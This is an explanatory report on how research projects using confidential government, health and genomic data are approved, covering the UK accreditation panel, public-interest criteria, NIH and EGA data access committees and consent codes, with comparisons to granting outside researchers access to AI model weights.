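# Who approves research on sensitive data, for what purpose, and what this implies for outside research on AI model weights

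## What is project approval, and what is it for?

Project approval is permission to carry out a specific piece of research on confidential material. It is separate from approval of the researcher, and even a well-qualified researcher cannot open any files without it. Statistical offices, health services and government departments have long used it to decide which studies may draw on tax, school, medical and census records that they could never publish. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar decision, because outside scientists want to examine the inside of those models and some studies may not be worth the risk.

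### One request and its gates

Suppose an economist wants to know whether people who grew up in care earn less as adults than people with similar schooling and family circumstances. *Longitudinal Education Outcomes*, a guide from ADR UK, a programme that funds research on government records, includes this question among its examples. To answer it, she needs linked school and tax records for the same people. The Department for Education owns such a dataset, Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO), which links people's records from schools, colleges and universities to their later employment, earnings and benefits. It covers around 39 million people in England (UK Data Service, 2026). The department does not give out copies. Researchers work on LEO inside the Secure Research Service, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). This is a secure data service, a controlled environment where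 approved researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away.

The economist first has to be accredited as a researcher. For full accreditation, ONS requires either a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics or three years of quantitative research experience. She must also take a course on data security, pass a test and accept a confidentiality declaration. Her accreditation lasts five years, and her name goes on a public register.

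Then she has to describe the study's aims, its methods and the data it needs. The Department for Education's *Accessing LEO data via the ONS SRS* (2023) requires at least a short paragraph of justification for every table she requests. She must also show a clear public benefit, which reviewers judge against criteria that Parliament approved in 2018, and commit to publishing what she finds. ONS staff check that the study is feasible and that the data are in proportion to the question, and the Centre for Applied Data Ethics, part of the UK Statistics Authority, reviews the ethics. After that, according to the department's *Apply to access the Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) dataset*, the department itself, the tax authority (HM Revenue and Customs) and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, must each consent, and a refusal by any of them stops the project.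 The Department for Education therefore has a say over studies of its own schools policy, which is a small conflict of interest.

The UK Statistics Authority, which by statute accredits both researchers and projects, gives the final approval. It acts on behalf of an independent Research Accreditation Panel, and the panel or a national ethics committee further reviews research that carries additional risk. Across all its projects in the year to September 2026, ONS reports a median of 50 working days from application to accreditation, and a median of 17 more before the data were ready to use.

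Even then, she can work only in certain places. The whole project must follow the access rules of its strictest dataset. ADR UK says she can use LEO from an ONS safe room, a SafePod (a small secure room with one workstation, usually at a university or research institute), or her own office if her employer has a security agreement with ONS. The Department for Education ruled out working from home in its 2023 guidance. ONS forbids access from abroad, bans phones except to receive login codes, and monitors the service continuously.

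Researchers need approval even for records without names, because people can sometimes be identified from the other details. Under the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, the statute behind most of this access, data are de-identified if they do not contain a person's identity and nobody is reasonably likely to deduce it from the data, alone or combined with other information. Removing names is not always enough to meet this standard. If a record shows that someone took a doctorate, moved to another region, spent a year on benefits and then changed industry, a former colleague who knew those facts could recognise the person and learn their earnings. Linking more records makes each person's record more distinctive. Because of this risk, a researcher who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifying information faces up to two years in prison. For tax data, an unauthorised disclosure is an offence unless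 the researcher reasonably believed that it was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public.

The last gate is output checking, because readers can also identify people from a published table. ONS staff inspect every result before it leaves, and the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) requires them to hold back any count of people below ten. The researcher must also change any total that would reveal a hidden count. If a table lists 60 care leavers in a district and 53 of them in work, anyone can subtract to find the missing 7, so she has to cut the total to 53 as well. Because this study concerns children in care, the economist must also round national and regional figures to the nearest ten and may publish nothing about these children at the level of a single school. The 2017 Act protects schools too, because it treats a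 corporate body as a person, so she can report that some kinds of school do badly by these children but cannot name a particular school.

Researchers may use machine learning inside the service if it produces tables, charts, written reports or code, but ONS does not let them export a trained model.

Statisticians call this arrangement the Five Safes: safe people, safe projects, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. Four of them match the gates the economist has just passed, and "safe data" covers removing identities before she arrives. Project approval belongs under "safe projects". The test there, according to the framework's website, *The Five Safes*, is whether a use of data is "appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible". In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, the economist Felix Ritchie and the philosopher Francesco Tava argue that this heading stands apart because it holds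 the big conceptual questions, while the others are mostly systems for carrying out the answers. They point to Australia, where the government consulted widely on a data-sharing law and most of the worries were about projects: who decides what is in the public interest, and what stops data approved for one purpose from being used for another.

### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the legal principle that addresses that second worry. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. For example, a shop that takes an address to deliver a sofa cannot pass it to a political campaign.

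The same clause makes an allowance for research. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains it in a draft for consultation, the *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Further use of data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, so the organisation can skip the usual case-by-case compatibility test. Anyone who collected data for research and now wants to use them for another purpose, such as marketing, still has to apply the test. A compatible purpose does not by itself make the use lawful. If people originally gave consent and the new study goes beyond what they agreed to, the organisation needs fresh consent or another legal ground.

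Article 89 also requires researchers relying on this allowance to work under safeguards, above all data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. The standard example is replacing names with codes. In one of the Board's illustrations, an education agency opens pupil records, including teachers' notes on behaviour and well-being, to outside researchers. Each applicant submits a plan stating which data the project will use and for what, and also needs ethical approval to use health data. Project approval here lets the agency show that the purpose really is research.

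Who gets the allowance therefore depends on the definition of scientific research, which EU legislators have not yet agreed on. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026 ahead of negotiations, the association Science Europe urged them to define research by its nature and methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation.

The UK inherited the GDPR, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 89 with new Articles 84A to 84D from 5 February 2026. Research still counts as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but the safeguards are not met if the work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. They are also not met if the purpose is to make decisions about a particular individual, unless the work is approved medical research. If an organisation collected the data on the basis of consent, research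 does not automatically count as compatible, and the organisation would ordinarily have to ask for consent again.

Someone who agrees to a diabetes study has agreed to that study, or perhaps to diabetes research, and the agreement would mean little if the records could then be used for anything. LEO is a harder case because nobody volunteered for it. Pupils and taxpayers give up their details because schools and tax offices require them. In its privacy notice, *Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO)*, the department promises them that accredited researchers use the de-identified data for specific projects, for the benefit of the public. Without project approval, the department could not keep that promise, because nothing would limit researchers to specific projects.

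Ritchie and Tava note that broken promises of this kind do damage far beyond the original problem, while well-run projects tend to go unnoticed by outsiders. They mention care.data, a plan to pool English family doctors' records that the health service abandoned after a public outcry, and Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts many did not owe. A data holder, the body that controls the records, therefore gets far more blame for approving a bad study than credit for approving a good one.

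### Four jobs in one decision

Approving a project does four different things at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

Project approval helps protect the people in the data, though other checks provide most of that protection. An economist who must justify each table will ask for fewer of them, and a reviewer can refuse a question that is itself likely to harm the people it concerns.

Project approval also keeps research within the terms on which the data was supplied. LEO can include records from UCAS, the body that handles British university applications. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 allows researchers to use those records only to study the choices open to applicants to English universities, equality of opportunity, or other areas that the Secretary of State has approved. A harmless, well-designed study of another topic could still fall outside those terms.

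Project approval is also a way to ration the service's resources. The service had 868 active projects in July 2026 and had started 254 in the previous twelve months. Each one takes up reviewers' and output checkers' time, storage, and desks in secure rooms. A project under the 2017 Act must finish within five years, and its coordinator has to keep storage to a minimum. Even if a weak project harms nobody, it delays a better one.

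The remaining purpose of project approval is to keep the arrangement acceptable to people who will never read an application. The duty to publish and the public list of accredited projects both help with this. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* lists each project's name, its researchers, the protected data they used and the date of accreditation, so people can at least find out about projects they might object to.

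### From records to model weights

The trained model that ONS will not let out of its building is similar to the models AI researchers want access to, but smaller. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies the levels of access a researcher can have to a model, based on a review of earlier studies and interviews with AI researchers. At the lowest level, a researcher can only send the model queries and read its answers, as any customer can. This lets her measure the model's behaviour but not explain it. The next level adds access to the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour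 by what happens inside the model, depends on these. Fine-tuning access lets the researcher train the model further on her own examples, for instance to see how easily its refusal to help with dangerous requests can be removed. A developer can offer both activations and fine-tuning through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own machines. The highest level is a full copy of the model, which allows any experiment but leaves the developer with no technical control over how it is used.

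Risk does not rise steadily from one of these levels of access to the next. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that describing access as a spectrum can mislead, partly because a user may be able to extract information about one component of a model through another. They also warn that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a single bad decision may pose a threat indefinitely, but that if developers keep researchers out while models are still fairly harmless, safety research may miss its best chance to prepare for more dangerous ones. Bucknall and Trager found that lack of access to the relevant models already often limits research, and that the access a study needs varies greatly between fields. That variation is a reason to judge requests project by project, as ONS does with tables.

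The rationing and public legitimacy purposes of project approval apply to model weights almost unchanged. The protection purpose changes because the main danger becomes the theft or misuse of a capable model, which could hurt people who don't appear in any dataset. The terms also change because the developer writes them, and the researcher often wants to test the developer's own product, whether from outside or as an evaluator embedded among its staff.

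## What counts as research in the public interest?

The economist who wants to study care leavers' earnings has to show that her work serves the public, and in the UK she can read the criteria in advance. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified data only for research in the public interest, and it requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish the conditions for such research. The Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) sets them out.

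The Authority takes "public interest" to mean the same as "public good", a phrase from an earlier statistics law. A project's primary purpose must be to serve it in at least one of six ways:

- providing evidence for decisions on public policy
- providing evidence for the delivery of public services
- providing evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy, society or quality of life of people in the UK, or of UK nationals and UK-born people living abroad
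- replicating, validating, challenging or reviewing existing research and research about to be published, official statistics included
- significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends, either by adding knowledge or by challenging widely accepted analyses
- improving the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research, again including official statistics

The care leavers study would qualify in several ways, and only one is needed. The word "primary" matters most for companies, which may benefit from a study as long as private gain is not its main purpose.

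### Criticism as a benefit

The criteria count checking and challenging the data holder's own work as a public benefit, which is unusual. Government statistics usually come from the same bodies that hold the underlying records, so anyone who suspects an error in a published figure needs those bodies' data to prove it. If a department could define public benefit for itself, it might decide that nobody gains from seeing its figures discredited. The criteria rule out that argument, so a researcher whose only aim is to find out whether ONS got a number wrong meets the public-interest condition without having to promise that any policy will improve.

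The Code of Practice, printed in the same document, is slightly stricter, describing replication as being in the public interest when it leads to improvements in existing research. The accreditation criteria, which decide whether a project goes ahead, have no such condition. This helps critics, because a failed replication often shows only that a result is unreliable, without providing a better one. The criteria also cover research not yet published, and the scheme accredits peer reviewers on the same terms as researchers, so they can check a paper against the data before publication.

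In 2021 the scheme accredited an investigation of racial bias in the outcomes of court cases in England and Wales, even though a finding of bias would have embarrassed the justice system. The UK Statistics Authority's *Successes of the Research Accreditation Panel 2021* includes the project as an example.

The data owner can refuse to share records even when a study meets the public-interest condition. A department can therefore withhold its data from a critical study, though it cannot have the study ruled out as contrary to the public interest. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the Act's research power also does not cover data that public authorities hold to provide health services or adult social care, however valuable the research might be.

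### The other conditions, and the 2026 draft

Public interest is one of several conditions, and the Authority is now rewriting them. It reviewed the criteria in 2025 with a survey and focus groups, and consulted on a new text for the *Digital Economy Act 2017* scheme from 31 July to 23 October 2026. The draft leaves the six ways of serving the public interest unchanged, and most of its changes are to the other conditions.

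The 2018 criteria require applicants to explain beforehand what the research is for and what effect they expect it to have. Afterwards they must publish all the results in a form likely to last, acknowledge the authority that supplied the data so that others can verify the work, and discuss useful findings with the people most concerned. The *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation draft adds that researchers must publish "within a reasonable timeframe". The draft also adds that, in exceptional circumstances, the Authority may allow researchers to publish later, or to leave out details that would jeopardise the project's contribution to the public interest, and the justification then goes on a public register.

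Some exception of this sort is easy to defend, since a study of how fraudsters exploit a benefit probably should not print instructions. But the draft does not limit the exception to dangerous details, so a department unhappy with a finding could argue that publishing it would do more harm than good. The register is the main protection against that, and it will work only if the justifications it lists are specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

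Under the 2018 text, the Authority may ask for evidence that applicants have considered ethical issues such as consent, the risks of new technologies, human oversight of the methods, and the public's views on the use of the data. The draft requires every proposal to discuss the ethical issues and include a strategy for reducing any harm the applicants foresee, but it no longer lists examples of those issues.

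The change to the data condition is small, but it could affect more applications. In 2018 the data had to suit the research and not exceed its requirements. The draft requires the data to be "necessary and proportionate", terms from data protection law. Under the old wording, the economist had to show that she would use every table she asked for. Under the new wording, a reviewer could accept that she would use children's exclusion records and still refuse them, because a slightly more precise estimate does not justify giving her access.

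Applicants must also name everyone who will see the data. The draft makes it slightly easier for them to gain accreditation, accepting two years of applied research experience in place of three years of quantitative work. It keeps the five-year limit on projects, after which a team that still needs the data must apply for renewal.

The Authority can also suspend a project or withdraw its accreditation partway through. The grounds are a breach of the Code, the loss of ethical approval, a court order, a data breach, or a finding that the research no longer serves the public interest. The last ground means that a project must keep serving the public interest, and could lose its accreditation even if nobody on it had broken a rule. The draft narrows the data-breach ground, which in 2018 included suspected breaches, and adds a ground for projects with no accredited researchers left.

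The secure data services would have one wholly new duty, which is to assess whether their handling of a dataset is consistent with public expectations and to raise any serious concerns with the data's owner or the Authority. They would therefore consider a version of the public-interest question before any researcher has applied.

As of early December 2026, the UK Statistics Authority had announced no outcome, so the 2018 criteria still apply. Its board makes the final decision, according to the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025). Parliament approved the 2018 criteria, and members of the panel that applies them have asked whether the new version must also go to Parliament.

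### Who applies the test

That panel is the Research Accreditation Panel, whose current terms of reference, from June 2026, are in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). The National Statistician, the UK's most senior government statistician, appoints an independent chair. The other members must include at least three representatives of the public bodies that supply data, a senior representative of the National Statistician, and at least six independent senior researchers. Earlier terms required only four independent members.

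Officials still outnumber independent members on the panel by eleven to seven, according to its website. The officials come from government departments, the devolved administrations and public bodies that run or fund research on official data. The independents include the chair, Paul Boyle, who is vice-chancellor of Swansea University, and two former senior government statisticians, one at ONS until 2018 and the other Scotland's chief statistician until 2022. All seven independents have made their careers in research, statistics or university leadership, so nobody on the panel is there simply as a member of the public. Members must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, step aside from decisions where they could appear to have a conflict.

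Most applications do not go to panel members for a decision. The secure data service checks each one against a screening tool that the panel has approved. If the project plainly meets the criteria, officials at the Authority accredit it and report it to the panel later, so that members can audit the decision. The rest go to panel members, and these are the more complex projects, including any that would link datasets for the first time. In 2020 the panel also asked to see every project using a dataset that was new to research, and in 2022 it asked for those where officials doubted that the method was valid.

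According to Boyle in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel five years delivering research*, officials cleared 55% of projects by themselves in 2025, in an average of 0.63 working days, and panel members reviewed the other 45% in an average of 3.1 days. The overall average fell from 19 days in 2021 to 1.75, a small part of ONS's 50-working-day median for the whole route.

Panel members normally consider projects in writing. They have five working days to respond, and every member assigned to an application must explicitly approve it. Under the Authority's guidance, three members are assigned, at least one of them independent, while the June 2026 terms set a quorum of four written responses. In either case, a single doubtful member can delay a project, and that member may be an official from a department that supplies data.

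Under its terms, the panel must publish a summary and its reasons when it rejects an application. Applicants can appeal within 28 working days, but only on the grounds that the panel departed from its procedures or that something else went materially wrong in the process. They cannot argue that the panel misjudged the value of the research. The appeal goes to a group made up of the panel's chair, one of its independent members (if possible, one who had no part in the decision) and the chair of the National Statistician's ethics committee. The group's decision is final. This is a weak form of appeal, though an applicant can rewrite the proposal and submit it again.

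### One project and five questions

The panel asks whether each project has a public benefit, whether the work has analytical merit and is feasible, whether the team has dealt with the privacy implications, and whether the project has passed a formal ethical review.

At a special meeting of the Research Accreditation Panel on 15 May 2025, for example, officials from ONS and the Department for Business and Trade presented a project called "Analysis to Incentivize Business Growth" and took questions. Ten panel members attended, three of them independent. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) do not mention any challenge to the project's public benefit. This is unsurprising, because research that helps government encourage growth is almost by definition evidence for policy.

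Members pressed harder on analytical merit. They asked about the methodology and what the application said on bias, and thought more research questions would have strengthened it. This was slightly at odds with the panel's position three years earlier. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2022) records that in March 2022 the panel agreed that policing researchers' biases was not its place and that the Code did not require a review of methods at this stage. That June it settled on a middle course, in which reviewers would ask whether a method was valid and could deliver the promised public good, and would worry less about whether it was practicable.

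The real obstacle was feasibility. The team wanted to use Real Time Information, the payroll data that employers send to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), but HMRC had not yet agreed. The panel therefore accredited the work only as an exploratory project using ONS data, and planned another special meeting for when HMRC gave its approval. The minutes contain no discussion of privacy safeguards or the ethical review, possibly just because the written application had already settled both.

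Researchers on exploratory projects cannot publish, so the panel had approved a project for its public benefit that could not yet meet the condition that results be open. This did little harm as a temporary arrangement. ONS has since proposed to stop offering exploratory status in its Secure Research Service. In December 2025 the panel agreed that the current arrangement was inefficient, though members were unsure whether some early-stage work would then have no way to get access.

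The missing HMRC approval also raised the question of whether the data's owners or the panel should decide first. In 2019 the panel had insisted that it would accredit only projects with full approval from the owners. At the 2025 meeting, the Authority's head of legal services advised that neither the Code nor the criteria required this. Members worried that applicants accredited first might use the panel's decision to press owners to release data. Under the June 2026 terms, owners should agree first, but the panel may make an exception in rare cases.

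There are arguments for either order. If owners decide first, the panel never considers the projects they turn down, so it cannot say publicly that a blocked study would have been worth doing. If the panel decides first, an owner who refuses a project is refusing one that an independent body has already judged to be in the public interest. Members feared this pressure, but it is useful to a critical researcher.

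The panel may also have lacked some of the expertise this project needed. A month later, an exercise mapping members' skills pointed to significant gaps in business and economics. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025), some members suspected that the way the exercise grouped research areas had exaggerated the gaps.

### Does the test exclude anything?

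Almost any competent social science adds to the understanding of some social or economic trend, so it is unclear whether a test this broad ever excludes anything.

The early record suggests that the UK's Research Accreditation Panel rarely refuses applications outright. By July 2020, after nearly a year of decisions and close to 100 accreditations, it had not completely rejected any application. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020) attribute this to the help that researchers receive while preparing their applications.

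Many of those applications did not pass at the first attempt, though. In November 2019 the panel accredited four of nine new projects and one of two resubmitted after major revisions. In July 2020 it accredited seven of nine new projects. Two meetings are a small sample, but approval was not automatic, since 11 of the 18 new projects passed the first time.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2019) record that members found applications on the whole lacked detailed discussion of their wider public benefit and needed more on ethical risks. The panel agreed that ONS staff should give applicants more support with those parts of the form. This suggests that the public-interest test did more to improve applications than to select projects. Some of the improvement may have been real, if having to explain who would use their findings led researchers to ask those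 people, but some was probably just better drafting.

The process has become much faster since then. The scheme accredited 23 projects in 2019, 122 in 2020, 170 in 2021, and more than 240 in 2025 by the time Boyle wrote his review that year. An official who clears a project in about half a day is checking that it fits the criteria and can hardly be assessing the research's value from scratch.

The number of applications the panel refuses is also a poor measure of what the scheme keeps out. Much of the screening happens while researchers are still talking to the data service, so in 2020 panel members asked for figures on the applications that stop before reaching them. Nobody counts the people who read the criteria and never apply. A company that wants payroll records for a marketing list, or a researcher unwilling to publish, has no reason to apply.

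Data owners are probably a bigger obstacle to research than the panel. In 2022 the panel discussed the limited use some departments were making of the Act's research power, and advised that departments would need to see some benefit to themselves before making data available (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 27 June 2022*, 2022). Three years later, Boyle still described public data as under-used in the review. A study can satisfy the panel on every question and still not go ahead because the records it needs are unavailable.

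The objection is largely right about the public-interest condition taken alone. The panel never rejected a project for offering the public too little at the meetings described here. But a stricter condition would give reviewers more discretion to decide which questions matter, and the easiest projects to dismiss would be unfashionable ones and those that annoy a department. A broad test combined with a duty to publish does little to choose between projects, but it protects critics. This works well when the main danger is a breach of privacy, because the other safeguards deal with that. It would work less well where the research itself could be dangerous, as some work on model weights could be.

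### A narrower rule and a shared one

The US Census Bureau, by contrast, requires academics who want to use confidential census or business records to show that their project will benefit the Bureau's programmes. They might do this by finding errors in a survey, improving the method for filling in missing answers, or producing new population estimates. A benefit to the public at large is not enough, because Title 13 of the US Code, the law that protects the Bureau's records, allows it to bring in outsiders as sworn temporary staff only to assist with the Bureau's own work.

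Critics can meet the American rule, because exposing a flaw in the Census Bureau's data helps the Bureau. The rule is much harder to meet for research that has no bearing on that data. In the UK, an economist evaluating a job-training scheme needs only to show that the findings would inform policy, while her American counterpart must show that the Bureau can use something in the work. A frontier AI developer would be following the Census Bureau's approach if it admitted outsiders only for research useful to its own models.

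Scotland has been considering whether several routes to data can share one test. Research Data Scotland, set up in 2020 to improve access to public data for research, runs a Researcher Access Service with its own approval process. In March 2025 it proposed applying the Digital Economy Act's conditions and the Code's principles to all qualifying scientific and statistical projects that use the service. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025) show that the panel supported the idea, provided that the panel kept the final decision on accreditation under the Act. Members also asked whether the data's owners thought the plan feasible, and considered how a similar approach might work across the UK. Roger Halliday, who runs Research Data Scotland, is an independent member of the panel and was at the meeting.

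A common test would reduce repetition for researchers. But any weakness in it would affect every service that adopted it, which is a reason to get the 2026 revision right.

### What the public means by "public good"

Officials and researchers wrote these definitions, and members of the public may not share them. In 2022 ADR UK and the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, held workshops on the question with several dozen people from across the UK. Participants wanted research to address real needs, including those of small groups and future generations. They wanted researchers to explain in plain language what they were doing with the data and to keep harm to a minimum, and they wanted members of the public to help decide whether a use of data serves the public good. Workshops of this size show how people reason when they have time to think about a subject, but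 not how many in the wider population would agree.

Much of this fits the existing criteria. The idea that a study may matter even if it helps only a few people is compatible with all six ways of serving the public interest, though the third requires a significant benefit. The wish to take part in the decision is harder to reconcile with the scheme. Under the 2018 criteria, an applicant might be asked to show that she had considered the public's views, but the 2026 draft leaves this out. The draft's closest substitute is the new duty on data services to judge what the public expects, which they could fulfil without asking anyone.

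## How do data access committees decide, and how fair are they?

Researchers who want health or genetic data usually have to ask a data access committee, a group that decides requests to use a particular dataset, rather than a statutory body like the Research Accreditation Panel. According to *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024), almost no law or policy anywhere governs how these committees work, so most write their own rules.

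In 2022 the same researchers surveyed 35 members of committees that control genomic data around the world. About a third served on a committee of two to four people, and 71% said committee work was not part of their job description. Four in ten said their committee's decisions had to be unanimous, another four in ten said a majority vote was enough, and 15% said the chair decided. The researchers recruited partly from a working group on committee standards, so careless committees are probably under-represented.

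Many committees control access to a single study, and the people who collected the data often help to run them. They know what the participants consented to and what conclusions the measurements can support. But the applicants may be their rivals, and a team that has spent years recruiting patients may want to publish its own papers first. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015) warned in *Controlled Access under Review* that such conflicts of interest can distort decisions, and that committee designers should take into account that data producers may want to withhold their data. An AI developer that decides which outsiders may examine its model is in a similar position.

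These committees also answer a narrower question than the UK panel. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) lists three things they check: whether the proposed use is permitted for the data, whether the researcher is qualified, and whether the project has the ethical and regulatory approvals it needs. The list does not include whether the research is worth doing. When participants signed a consent form, they said what kind of research they would accept, and the committee's main job is to hold researchers to it.

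### A request to dbGaP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic data and information about participants' health and traits from many of the studies NIH funds. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants to search dbGaP for inherited variants that raise the risk of melanoma.

Some limits on a researcher's use of NIH data are set before she proposes a study. The institution that deposited each dataset has certified to NIH what its participants' consent allows, usually by choosing a standard limit such as general research, health research or research on one named disease. People in the same study may have agreed to different things, so a dataset can contain several "consent groups", each with its own limits, and she needs permission for each group. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues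 counted 3,598 groups across 2,425 studies in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard* (2023).

She cannot apply herself, because NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires the applicant to be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Her supervisor applies instead, and she works on the project under him. He writes a research use statement covering the objectives, the study design, the analysis plan and how the work fits the limits on the data, as NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires.

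The request goes next to a signing official, who can make legal commitments on the university's behalf. The official can send the request back or co-sign it, and co-signing makes the university responsible for the data along with the professor.

An NIH committee sees the request only after that. Each dataset belongs to one committee. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* explains that some committees serve one NIH institute, some serve several, and others serve a single research initiative, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas. Members are federal employees with relevant expertise, so most of the university scientists who collected the data have no part in the decision.

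Committee members compare the research use statement with the limits on how the data may be used. The melanoma study would fit data that participants gave for health research, but not data they gave only for diabetes research. Members may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the work could harm a group of people, for instance by stigmatising them. They then approve the request, return it for revision or reject it with a comment explaining why.

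Approval lasts a year, after which the professor must either renew the project or close it and delete the data. In both cases he reports on progress, publications, any intellectual property and any breach of the terms. NIH also publishes who has asked for data and for what purpose.

NIH's data use agreement exempts the investigators who supplied a dataset, and their collaborators, from the limit on the scope of research, provided they have any ethical approval they need and meet the study's other terms. This makes sense for people who recruited the participants themselves, but it means outsiders have to ask permission to study questions that the original team can already pursue.

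### How often committees say yes

NIH receives about 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 senior researchers, according to NIH (2026), which gives no approval rate. In slides introducing its 2014 data-sharing policy, NIH reported that it had received 30,374 requests since 2007 and approved 20,272, or two thirds. The other third would include requests that committees had returned for revision or had not yet decided, so it is not a refusal rate.

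Most of the common reasons for rejection that NIH lists are clerical: the ethics board's letter does not meet the requirements, a named collaborator works at another institution, or someone has given a private email address. The exception is a research use statement that does not fit the limits on how the data may be used. None of the listed reasons concerns the value of the research.

Applicants' waiting times varied. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed 80 people who had used dbGaP. It found that 37.5% had their first data within three months of starting the application, and another 37.5% waited three to four months. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, a scientist at Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several committees answered in one to three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's committee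 had promised 21 working days and had recently been taking two months. This is one person's complaint, but the committees work for the same agency under the same policy.

Very few approved projects appear to violate NIH's terms. By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and found 38 violations, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. But GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2025 that NIH does not proactively audit whether researchers follow specific security requirements, so it may miss violations that nobody reports.

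### When the data producer names the committee

The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) stores similar data, but each data producer names the committee that decides on access to its datasets. For example, one committee covers a study of small intestinal cancers at a hospital in Amsterdam, and another covers data from a Spanish programme on undiagnosed rare diseases. A researcher who wants to combine datasets may therefore need approval from several committees that work at different speeds. In the 2024 survey, 36% of members said their committee took less than a week to decide, but 27% said it took about a month or more. Lawson and colleagues estimate that a researcher who needs approval from four committees will probably wait at least a month.

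Data producers can let an independent committee decide who gets their data. UK10K, a British genome-sequencing project that deposited its data in the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), used an existing committee at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, to judge outside applicants. According to *‘Pop-Up’ Governance* (2015), that committee was independent of the project and had no stake in who got the data. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Finding out whether it changed any decisions would require comparing them with those the project's own scientists would have made.

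NHS England, which runs the health service in England and holds national collections of patient records, takes outside advice on requests for data but makes the decisions itself. Until 2023, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) advised NHS Digital, which then held the records. When NHS England absorbed NHS Digital, it replaced IGARD with the Advisory Group for Data, which includes both NHS England staff and independent members.

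IGARD's minutes show how it handled members' interests. At the meeting on 5 August 2021, two members declared professional links to AIMES Management Service, a company named on one of the applications. The group decided there was no conflict because neither member had any connection with the application or the staff involved (IGARD, 2021). The minutes give the members' names and the group's reason, so a reader who thinks the decision too lenient can dispute it. Most data access committees do not publish their decisions, according to Rahimzadeh and colleagues.

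### Turning consent into codes

Committees often differ over what a consent form means. In the 2024 survey, 29% of members said that differing interpretations within their own committee commonly caused delays, and 37% said that their committee rarely or never looked at the original form. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ban on "commercial use". Some committees read it as excluding companies, so they would refuse a drug company doing basic research. Others read it as excluding research for commercial purposes, whoever does it, and may accept the same company.

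Researchers first tried to fix this in 2016 with 19 standard labels called Consent Codes. The labels had no structure, and according to *Getting your DUCs in a row* (2024) nobody could vary or reverse the meaning of any of them. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, then developed them into the Data Use Ontology, which it approved as a standard in 2019. An ontology here is a vocabulary whose terms have fixed definitions and relations to one another, so software can reason with them.

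By 2023 it had 18 terms. Five are permissions:

- no restrictions
- general research use
- health, medical or biomedical research
- research on a specific disease
- research on population origins or ancestry

The other 13 are modifiers, which add conditions such as ethical approval or not-for-profit use only.

The permissions form a hierarchy in which research on a specific disease counts as health research, and health research counts as general research. A melanoma project therefore matches data that participants gave for general research, health research, or research on melanoma or a disease category that includes it. A project on health in general cannot use data that participants gave only for melanoma research.

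By February 2021, data holders had applied the codes to more than 200,000 datasets. This total overstates how widely the standard had been adopted, because about 203,900 of the datasets belonged to one Japanese network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other institutions using the codes accounted for roughly 2,500.

A better measure is whether the codes can express what consent forms say. In a 2023 paper, Lawson and colleagues translated 3,575 limits on the use of dbGaP data into codes by hand. They asked five experts, most of them chairs of NIH committees, about the doubtful ones. They could translate 93% fully and another 3% in part. The failures were mostly limits that named a field of study, such as ageing or smoking, or a loose group of disorders, where the codes need a specific disease. A limit to "brain health and disease" fitted only in part, because the disease catalogue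 behind the codes has an entry for brain disease but none for brain health.

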